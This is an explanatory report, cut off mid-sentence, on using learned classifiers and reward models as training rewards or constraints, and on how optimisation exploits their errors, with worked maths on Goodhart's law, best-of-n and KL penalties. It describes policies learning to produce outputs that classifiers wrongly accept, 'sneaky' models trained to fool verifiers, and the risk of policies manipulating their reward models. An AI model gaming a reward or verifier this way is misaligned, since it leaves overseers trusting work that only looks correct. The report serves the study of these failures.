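# Using a learned classifier as a reward or constraint: what happens when a system is optimised against the classifier's errors

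## What does it mean to use a learned classifier as a reward or a constraint?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, to a category. A learned classifier gets its rule from labelled examples instead of from a programmer. Classifiers usually sort things that would exist without them, but developers of AI systems also use them to train a second system. The second system produces outputs, the classifier scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more common. The classifier's mistakes can then affect what the second system produces, because it can learn to produce outputs that the classifier gets wrong.

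In a clear example from robotics, *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) taught a robot arm to push a stick of computer memory into its slot and to do three other insertion jobs. The arm learned by reinforcement learning, which means it tried movements, received a number (the reward) and shifted towards movements that had earned more reward. To supply the reward while the arm was working, the researchers trained a separate neural network for each job that takes pictures from cameras on the arm's wrist and returns a value between 0 and 1. The arm got a reward of 1 if the value was above 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

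An operator collected training pictures by steering the arm remotely and pressing a button to mark success. Pictures recorded with the button down counted as successes (about 1,500 per job) and the rest as failures (about 3,000). The failures included deliberate near misses, such as a stick pushed only halfway in or touching the wrong slot. The network then stayed fixed while the arm learned.

The value between 0 and 1 is the classifier's *score*, and 0.85 is the *threshold* for passing. The system that learns is the *policy*, mathematically a probability distribution over outputs (here, movements) given the situation. Training starts from the *base policy*. The *true objective* is what the designers want, a properly seated stick. The *proxy* is the measurable substitute that is rewarded, a picture that scores above 0.85.

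Proxy and true objective come apart wherever the classifier errs, and two rates describe how often it does. Write $s$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold. For a classifier of success,

$$\text{true positive rate}=P(s>t\mid \text{success}),\qquad \text{false positive rate}=P(s>t\mid \text{failure}).$$

Raising the threshold lets fewer failures through but leaves more real successes unrewarded. You can't tell from a single accuracy figure how often a classifier makes each kind of error. The memory-stick experiment follows the recipe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), who typically trained their classifiers on 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure. These classifiers generally got more than 95 per cent of evaluation pictures right. On a set with those proportions, a classifier that labelled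 every picture a failure would be 83 per cent accurate, and one that was 95 per cent accurate could be passing as many as 6 per cent of the failures. Their robots still reached a 100 per cent success rate on the reported tasks, but people corrected most of the policies during training, and the team gathered extra pictures where a classifier was making mistakes.

### Why developers use a classifier

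People use a learned classifier mainly because the goal is hard to write down as a rule. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for robot learning, point out that a robot working from camera images needs a perception system to determine whether it has finished its task. For one of their tasks, inserting a component into a circuit board, they could write a rule based on the position of the arm's tip. But that rule assumes that the gripper holds the part rigidly, and if the part slips, the tip's position no longer shows where the part is. Most tasks don't allow even a rule like this. The problem is harder still for language models, because nobody has a formula for "helpful" or "harmless".

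A person could judge each attempt instead, but reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) calls labelling every one by hand impractical. The expense of human labels also shapes research on this subject. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied *reward models*, which are classifiers trained on preferences between pairs of outputs and then used as rewards. They wanted to know how far a policy could be optimised against a reward model before the results got worse by human standards. Asking humans would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller ones to imitate it. An experiment's *gold standard* is the more trusted evaluator, here the large reward model, that it uses to measure the true objective.

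In mathematics and programming, developers often use a *verifier*, a program or model that judges an answer right or wrong by comparing it with an answer key or running tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that verifiers are attractive because they are cheap, need no human annotation, and have a reputation for being hard to game. Much of the survey presents evidence against that reputation.

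### Five places for a classifier in the loop

In the formulas below, $x$ is the situation or prompt, $y$ is an output, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's outputs.

The robot arm illustrates the simplest use, in which the classifier supplies the whole *reward* and training looks for the policy with the highest pass rate:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{s(x,y)>t\}\big]$$

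The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Some developers drop the threshold and use the score itself as the reward. The 2019 robotics paper recommends the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success, which is 0 when that probability is 1 and falls steeply as it shrinks. Reward models for language also work without a threshold.

A classifier of something unwanted can enter as a *penalty*. Let $r$ be a reward for helpfulness and $c$ a classifier's score for harm. The policy then maximises

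$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y),$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is an exchange rate between the two. Developers commonly set $\lambda$ by hand, and a poor choice gives either a harmful model or a uselessly timid one.

A *constraint* avoids naming the exchange rate. The designer states how much harm is tolerable, on average, and maximises reward within that limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le b$$

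Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained language models this way. Crowdworkers marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and a "cost model" learned to give harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every reply, then replaced it with a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible reply. This weaker limit allows very safe replies to offset a harmful one. To enforce it, they used a Lagrange multiplier, the same $\lambda$ as in the penalty, which the training procedure raises while the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers when the average is below it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, estimate $\lambda$ once on a small set of prompts, then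 use the penalised reward to choose among a model's replies without changing its weights.

A *filter* discards outputs that score badly and leaves the rest as they were. If $s$ is now a score for some fault, the surviving outputs follow the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x,y)\le t\}}{P(s\le t\mid x)}.$$

Developers filter a model's outputs before they reach users or enter a training set. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) prompted a model for matched pairs of truthful and deceptive replies, and kept a pair only when a second language model, acting as judge, confirmed it. About 90 per cent of prompts yielded a confirmed pair.

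The most indirect use is as an *aid to labellers*. The classifier decides who examines an output:

$$\text{label}(y)=\begin{cases}\text{costly labeller's verdict} & \text{if } s(x,y)>t\\ \text{cheap labeller's verdict} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) introduced such a scheme, and Hollinsworth and colleagues extended it to larger models. Their classifier is a *probe*, a small model that reads the internal activations of a language model, and it flags replies that look deceptive. Both papers simulate the labellers with fixed values: 2 for a lie that the probe misses (the cheap labeller falls for it), 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie that the probe catches. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the values into choices:

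$$P(\text{lie preferred to truth})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

With these numbers, a missed lie is preferred to the truth 73 per cent of the time and a caught lie 12 per cent. (The 2025 paper prints 5 per cent for the caught lie, but the formula gives 12, as Hollinsworth and colleagues report.) The policy never receives the probe's score, but it learns from a reward model trained on these labels, so the probe's mistakes still affect it indirectly.

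### Two kinds of error

The term "false positive" causes a good deal of confusion in this literature because "positive" means whatever category the classifier was built to detect. For Gupta and Joshi, a positive is a correct answer, so a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. For Hollinsworth and colleagues, a positive is a lie, so a false positive is an honest reply that the probe flags. The error that lets a bad output through is therefore a false positive in the first paper and a false negative in the second.

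This report uses neutral names for the classifier's two kinds of error. An *accepted error* is a bad output that the classifier passes, and a *wrongful rejection* is a good output that it rejects.

| | The output is good | The output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier passes it** | Correct pass (success classifier: true positive; harm detector: true negative) | **Accepted error** (success classifier: false positive; harm detector: false negative) |
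| **Classifier fails it** | **Wrongful rejection** (success classifier: false negative; harm detector: false positive) | Correct rejection (success classifier: true negative; harm detector: true positive) |

The share of bad outputs that pass is the false positive rate for a success classifier and one minus the true positive rate for a harm detector. A lie detector with a true positive rate of 99 per cent therefore lets through 1 lie in 100, at least on the kind of data its builders used to measure that rate.

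Both kinds of error do harm. A string-matching checker that expects "1/2" may reject "0.5", and the policy then loses credit for correct work. With the lie detector, each wrongful rejection sends an honest reply to the expensive labeller. Accepted errors reward the policy for bad work, and they are worst when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce repeatedly. These are *exploitable errors*. Johannsmeier and Narang added their near misses to the training pictures to reduce accepted errors, because a robot arm can easily half-insert a stick by chance while it is learning.

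### Optimisers, and how hard they push

How much an accepted error matters depends on how hard the system selects for a high score. The simplest optimiser, *best-of-n*, draws $n$ outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining anything. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many rounds so that it comes to produce high-scoring outputs on the first attempt, and it can end up favouring outputs that the base policy would hardly ever have produced. Gradient search changes a single output directly, without using a policy. If the classifier is a neural network, calculus gives the small change to an image, or to a numerical description of a molecule, that raises the score fastest, and the search repeats that step many times. Unless the designer adds some restraint, the search can move far from ordinary images or molecules.

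Researchers usually measure this *optimisation pressure* by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 0 means that nothing has changed, and if every output of the new policy is 20 times likelier than before, the divergence is about 3 nats. Filters also exert pressure, because when a filter passes a share $p$ of the outputs, each output that passes becomes $1/p$ times likelier. The divergence is then $\log(1/p)$, which is 0.69 nats for a filter that passes half of the outputs and 4.6 nats for one that passes 1 in 100.

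For best-of-n, papers long used the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ to calculate the KL divergence from the original model. It gives about 6 nats for 1,000 draws and about 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the reward favours 1. With ten draws, the procedure returns 0 with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The true divergence is then just under 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. With more draws, the formula's value grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$. The formula is accurate when each individual output is very improbable, as with long passages of text, and $n$ is not too large.

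Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score, and they advise against using it to compare optimisers. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL divergence works well within one method and remains the conventional measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for example, expresses optimisation effort as a KL budget. If the divergence grows too large, the result can be *over-optimisation*, in which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls.

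Developers also use the divergence as a brake. They subtract it from the reward, with a weight $\beta$, so that the policy has to earn any departure from where it started:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The same $\beta$ allows different amounts of drift in models of different sizes, which is why Hollinsworth and colleagues fixed the divergence itself, at 0.15, and had a controller adjust $\beta$ to hold it there. For any given $\beta$ the problem has an exact solution:

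$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy under the penalty is the base policy with each output reweighted by its reward. If the reward is 1 for outputs the classifier passes and 0 for those it fails, and $\beta$ is 0.1, each passing output becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to each failing one. This factor is the same for outputs the classifier passes by mistake as for real successes.

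## Why do a classifier's few errors multiply under optimisation?

Developers measure a classifier's accuracy as an average over a test set, a fixed collection of labelled inputs. If the classifier misjudges a kind of input that makes up a thousandth of the set, its accuracy falls by only a thousandth. When developers use the classifier's score to train a policy, the mix of inputs changes because the policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well. A rare kind of bad output that scores very well therefore becomes more common.

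A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 20 per cent of the base policy's outputs are good, and the classifier scores them 2. Another 79.9 per cent are bad and score 0. The remaining 0.1 per cent are also bad but score 4. With a passing threshold of 1, the classifier's only mistakes are in this last group, the accepted errors, so it is right about 999 outputs in 1,000. A test set of 1,000 outputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no accepted errors.

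Now multiply the probability of each output by $e^{b\times\text{score}}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact solution under a KL penalty, with $b=1/\beta$, so a larger $b$ means more optimisation pressure. At $b=2$ the arithmetic is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{good: }&0.2\times e^{4}=10.92\\
\text{plainly bad: }&0.799\times e^{0}=0.80\\
\text{accepted errors: }&0.001\times e^{8}=2.98
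\end{aligned}
$$

The total is 14.70, so good outputs now make up $10.92/14.70=74.3$ per cent and accepted errors 20.3 per cent. The same sum for other values of $b$ gives this table:

| $b$ | Good | Plainly bad | Accepted errors | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 63.4% | 34.3% | 2.3% | 1.36 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 74.3% | 5.4% | 20.3% | 2.30 | 1.91 |
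| 3 | 33.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 3.33 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.01% | 93.7% | 3.87 | 6.34 |

The true objective, the share of good outputs, more than triples and then falls far below its starting point. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. The classifier has not changed, but its accuracy on the policy's outputs has dropped from 99.9 per cent to 6.3 per cent.

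The turning point comes from a simple rule. If $p_i$ is the share of one kind of output, $s_i$ its score and $\bar s$ the current average score, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{db}=p_i\,(s_i-\bar s).$$

A kind of output gains share while its score is above the average and loses share once the average passes it. At first, plainly bad outputs keep the average low, and good outputs grow at their expense. Once the plainly bad outputs have nearly gone, the average can keep rising only if accepted errors replace good outputs. The average reaches the good outputs' score of 2 at $b\approx1.67$, where their share peaks at 78 per cent. The ratio of accepted errors to good outputs starts at 1 to 200 and grows about 7.4-fold with each unit of $b$, even while the share of good outputs is still rising.

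The collapse depends on accepted errors scoring *higher* than good outputs. If both scored 2, the ratio would stay at 1 to 200 however large $b$ became, and the share of good outputs would level off at 99.5 per cent. A pass-or-fail reward works like this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general ceiling on the share of accepted answers that are right:

$$\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F}$$

Here $p$ is the share of right answers before checking, $T$ is the verifier's true positive rate and $F$ its false positive rate. Asking the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict removes random variation but not consistent mistakes, and a counterexample in the same paper shows that this can lower the ceiling. Suppose 40 per cent of answers are right, and the verifier always passes nine-tenths of those. Of the wrong answers, 60 per cent pass on three calls out of four and the rest pass on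 one call in twenty. With a single call, 56.1 per cent of accepted answers are right. With a majority over very many calls, the wrong answers that usually passed now always pass, and the figure drops to 50 per cent.

Even with a pass-or-fail check, the ratio of wrong passes to correct ones stays fixed only within a single task. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled programmers using a language model that retries until its code passes human-written unit tests, with a penalty for code that passes despite a hidden bug. More attempts soon brought diminishing returns and then losses. The model solves easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where code that passes is more likely to be wrong.

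### The same example with best-of-n

With best-of-n, an accepted error can win only if it turns up among the draws. In the example, the chance that $n$ draws contain at least one is

$$1-0.999^n,$$

which is 1 per cent for 10 draws, 9.5 per cent for 100, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. When one turns up it always wins, because nothing good outscores it. A good output wins if there is no accepted error and at least one draw is good, which has probability $0.999^n-0.799^n$. That is 88.4 per cent for 10 draws, and it peaks at 97.2 per cent for 24. It then falls to 36.8 per cent for 1,000 draws and 5 per cent for 3,000.

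This peak is much higher than the 78 per cent under exponential reweighting, although the classifier and the base policy are the same. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an accepted error gains no more from a score of 4 than from a score of 2.1. Reweighting also takes into account how far the error's score is above the others. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two procedures behave the same way in the limit where outputs grow long and $n$ grows exponentially with their length. This example, with three kinds of output, is far from that limit.

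*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports this rise and fall with a real learned verifier. The verifier estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the solution with the highest estimate became the answer. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, which the paper attributes to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer helped, because a solution with a mistakenly high score then had only one vote. With 100 solutions, voting worked best among the top 3 to 5, and with 3,200 it worked best among about the top 30.

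If a filter keeps the top 1 per cent of outputs by score, no output becomes more than 100 times likelier, so accepted errors that started at 0.1 per cent can reach at most 10 per cent. In the example they reach that limit, because all of them are in the top 1 per cent, and a filter that keeps only the top 0.1 per cent keeps only errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a general bound. If the proxy's average error under some trusted distribution is at most $c$, then the proxy overestimates the true value of a random choice from the top fraction $f$ by at most $c/f$ on average. The quality of the top-scoring outputs therefore matters far more than average accuracy. *Whether or Where?* (2026) accordingly evaluates reward models for best-of-n by measuring how true quality varies with an output's rank by score.

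The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n also comes from ranks. Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that the base policy's ranks are spread evenly. All $n$ draws fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(nu^{n-1})\big]=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

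The derivation assumes that no two outputs share a score and that each output is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 1,000 draws and a $\delta$ of one in a trillion, the error is at most about two millionths of a nat. The three-way example violates the no-ties assumption because every good output scores exactly 2. For 1,000 draws, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true figure is 4.30 with ties broken at random.

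### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. His remark became Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace this wording to a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin. A measure can fail this way through several mechanisms, which need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) name four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

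**Regressional** effects come from noise. Suppose a reward model learned from a few hurried judgements, so that each reply's score is its true quality plus a random error. Picking the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which showed that the option you choose will disappoint you on average even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their simplest case, in which three options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate is then too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54.

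The proof takes one line. Let $v$ be an option's true value and $\hat v$ its estimate. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_k-v_k\ \ge\ \hat v_k-v_m\ \ge\ \hat v_m-v_m,$$

because $v_m\ge v_k$ and $\hat v_k\ge\hat v_m$. The right-hand side averages zero when estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment, averages zero or more. Errors that the options share do less damage. If a reward model overrates every reply to a prompt by the same amount, the same reply still wins.

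Disappointment is a milder problem than the collapse in the worked example. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality $X$ and noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\text{score}]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\text{score}-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the replies' true quality and the classifier's error have equal variances, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better, so a higher score still means a better reply on average. Whether this remains true for other kinds of noise depends on how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

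Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four and say that no imperfect metric can avoid it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the taxonomy, objects that this is just the irreducible error of using an imperfect proxy, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is fair for well-behaved noise, since a developer can predict the shortfall and more optimisation still improves the true outcome. Cleaner labels reduce the noise but don't remove it. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate back towards what was plausible beforehand. This corrects the expectation but often leaves the choice unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where it also improves the choice. If true values mostly lie within a few points of zero and every score is exactly 10 too high or too low, a score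 near 10 almost certainly contains an error of +10, and you can subtract it.

**Causal** effects arise when a feature goes along with success without producing it. Suppose a robot inserts memory sticks, and the gripper is open in every training picture of success because the operator let go once the stick was in place. A classifier could learn to detect an open gripper. It would do well on the operator's pictures, but the robot could then collect its reward by opening the gripper early. Adding pictures in which the gripper is open and the stick is not in its slot would help, whereas more pictures from the same operator would only repeat the pattern. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for text. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then produces longer answers that are no better. They expect this to look much like the regressional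 effect in their measurements, since the score rises by more than the quality does.

**Extremal** effects occur when selection pushes outputs into a region where the learned relationship no longer holds. The classifier may have learned a rule that is too simple but works well enough on ordinary inputs, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes. For example, if longer answers really were better throughout the training data, the reward model had no examples from which to learn where extra length stops helping, so it may keep rewarding length past that point.

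The worked example shows this mechanism. The chance that an output is good rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 2, but is back to 0 at a score of 4. The normally distributed noise described above could not produce that reversal. Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that regressional effects under their assumptions could not fully explain their own results, because true quality eventually fell. They expect that extremal effects caused most of the fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the same idea, that best-of-n fails because it finds replies unlike those the reward model learned from. Its method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each reply's score. In its experiments, results with the penalty kept improving as more replies were drawn, while results from plain best-of-n rose and then fell. This is decent evidence for the explanation, although the penalty could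 also be removing some ordinary noise.

Better data can fix extremal errors if it covers the region that optimisation reaches. In the example, if people label some high-scoring outputs and retraining lowers the score of every accepted error from 4 to 0, the share of good outputs at $b=4$ is 99.9 per cent instead of 6.3. A partial fix mostly delays the decline. If retraining catches nine-tenths of the accepted errors, good outputs peak at 92 per cent instead of 78, but fall to 40 per cent at $b=4$ and 8 per cent at $b=5$. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' analysis of repeated retraining, in which, under simplifying assumptions, fresh human labels reduce the extremal part of the loss but not the regressional part. It is hard to know when to collect these labels, because at $b=1$, when outputs are improving fastest, a developer who checked 100 random outputs would expect to find only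 about two accepted errors.

**Adversarial** effects involve another agent with aims of its own. Someone who knows that a company screens its training data with a harm classifier may write harmful text specifically to pass it, so the classifier's error rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to what gets through. Manheim and Garrabrant also count incentives as adversarial, citing the story of British officials in colonial India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. A policy trained on a classifier's score looks rather like the cobra breeders, since the developer both chose the metric and rewards the policy for raising it. Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. They thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do that, and warned that the trends they measured might not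 hold for stronger ones. Collecting more data helps only until the adversary adapts, so labelling has to continue for as long as the adversary keeps adapting.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in a set order as optimisation pressure rises: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A developer therefore learns little about the failures heavier optimisation will cause by dealing with noise under light optimisation.

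### Adversarial examples as the limit of strong search

In the worked example, as $b$ grows without limit, the policy ends up producing only its highest-scoring outputs, all of which are accepted errors. The base policy still matters a little, because reweighting cannot create an output whose original probability was zero. Gradient search on a single input doesn't have even that restriction and looks for a high score anywhere in the space of possible inputs. It often finds an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately constructed, frequently by making a small change to an ordinary one, so that a neural network gets it wrong. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have found adversarial examples in all kinds of neural networks. Despite their name, adversarial examples don't require an agent with aims of its own. A mechanical search for a high score can produce them, and in that respect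 they are closest to the extremal mechanism.

Suppose the base policy produces a particular output that the classifier wrongly accepts once in a trillion outputs. No practical test set would contain it, and best-of-n would need about 700 billion draws for an even chance of finding it. A gradient search doesn't depend on drawing it by chance. Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because the policy has to produce a wrongly accepted output by chance before training can reinforce it, but each reward makes similar outputs more common, so the next one comes sooner.

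A low error rate on a test set can't show that a classifier has no exploitable errors, but researchers can measure how much training it takes to find one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained "sneaky" models to write incorrect solutions that a verifier would score highly, and counted the training steps each model needed to succeed. The models generally needed more steps against larger verifiers, and against verifiers that had been through more rounds of training on such solutions.

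## In theory, when does more optimisation stop helping or do harm?

Knowing the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law doesn't tell a developer whether a particular reward will fail under pressure. Researchers have proved several theorems about this, and many of them start from the same equation, in which the score $s$ of an output is its true value $v$ plus an error $\varepsilon$:

$$s=v+\varepsilon$$

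The equation always holds, because the error is defined as the gap between the score and the true value. The theorems rest on different assumptions about how large the errors get and whether they depend on the true value.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 1 draw in 740 exceeds 3, and about 1 in a billion exceeds 6. In a power law, the chance of exceeding $t$ falls much more slowly. If that chance is $t^{-3}$, doubling $t$ always divides it by 8, and 1 draw in a billion exceeds 1,000. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-kt}$ for every positive $k$. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

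With heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policy then gets as high an average score as you like while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy as small as you like. It does this by making outputs with extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose the base policy's scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. If a new policy scores above 1,000 once in 100 outputs instead of once in a billion, its average score rises by about 15 points, and its KL divergence is 0.15 nats. If it instead scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

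In general, gaining about $c$ points from outputs that score above $t$ means producing them with probability $c/t$, and the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(s>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P(s>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain in the mean of $s$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises. This does not happen with a light tail. For example, if $P(s>t)=e^{-t}$, any policy that raises the mean of $s$ by 10 must have a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats from the original policy.

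Meanwhile the true value hardly changes. The policy that targets scores above a million behaves almost exactly like the base policy in 99,999 of 100,000 outputs. If the true value is light-tailed, a divergence near zero can barely change its average. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. A larger $\beta$ doesn't prevent it, because a policy can still get high scores with as small a divergence as necessary.

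The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, possibly with some gain in true value. They are more pessimistic about what happens when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence, and they expect the true value to end up near where it started. Their argument for this relies on a toy model and is not a proof.

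Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value lead to a much better result. As the KL penalty loosens, the average true value of the optimal policy grows without limit, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. You can see why from the exact solution under a KL penalty, again with $b=1/\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{bv}\,e^{b\varepsilon}$$

If the errors are independent of the true value, the factor $e^{b\varepsilon}$ boosts good and bad outputs equally. It cancels out of the distribution of $v$, which is the same as if the developer had optimised the true value directly. (The average of $e^{b\varepsilon}$ has to be finite, as it is for normally distributed errors at every $b$.)

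Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, while the smaller model's scores for random strings again looked normal. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would take about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

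The light-tailed scores of these two open models suggest that their errors are light-tailed too, so the catastrophic theorem's assumption of heavy tails probably fails for them. The reassuring theorem's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent of true value. Light-tailed, independent errors should rule out over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues had already observed it in reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on true value, though they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

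### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model optimisation as selecting the outputs whose scores are in the top fraction $\alpha$, then ask whether score and true value still correlate among them. The correlation falls to zero under a *weak* Goodhart's law, which makes further selection useless, and turns negative under a *strong* one, which makes further selection harmful.

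The outcome again depends on the tails. If true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponentially distributed, the average true value rises and then levels off as selection gets stronger. With power-law errors, it rises, falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection. If value and error are both normal, the correlation approaches zero so slowly that the average true value keeps rising.

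When errors follow a power law, value and score are negatively correlated among the outputs that pass, because the larger the error an output needs to pass, the more its error tends to exceed that amount. If errors exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ and the passing score is 10, an output worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass. Errors that large average 15, so its average score when it passes is also 15. An output worth 1 needs an error of only 9. Errors above 9 average 13.5, so its average score when it passes is 14.5, which is lower than the worthless output's.

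El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how much selection it takes to do harm. If score and true value have correlation $\rho$ before selection and the error is heavy-tailed, keeping a fraction smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99 that fraction is 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In a small simulation, they compared 100,000 settings of a content recommender using a measure that had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction but underestimated how far users drift towards whatever they have been shown. The setting it ranked highest scored 986 on the true objective, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

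These theorems also assume that errors are independent of true value, except in one worst case. In that case, errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have heavier tails for worse outputs. As selection tightens, the average true value of the selected outputs falls without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang doubt that independence holds for deployed algorithms.

### When errors depend on the true value

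Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and worked through two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$ (this $b$ is unrelated to optimisation pressure), and $a$ is larger than $b$. As the passing score $m$ rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass approaches

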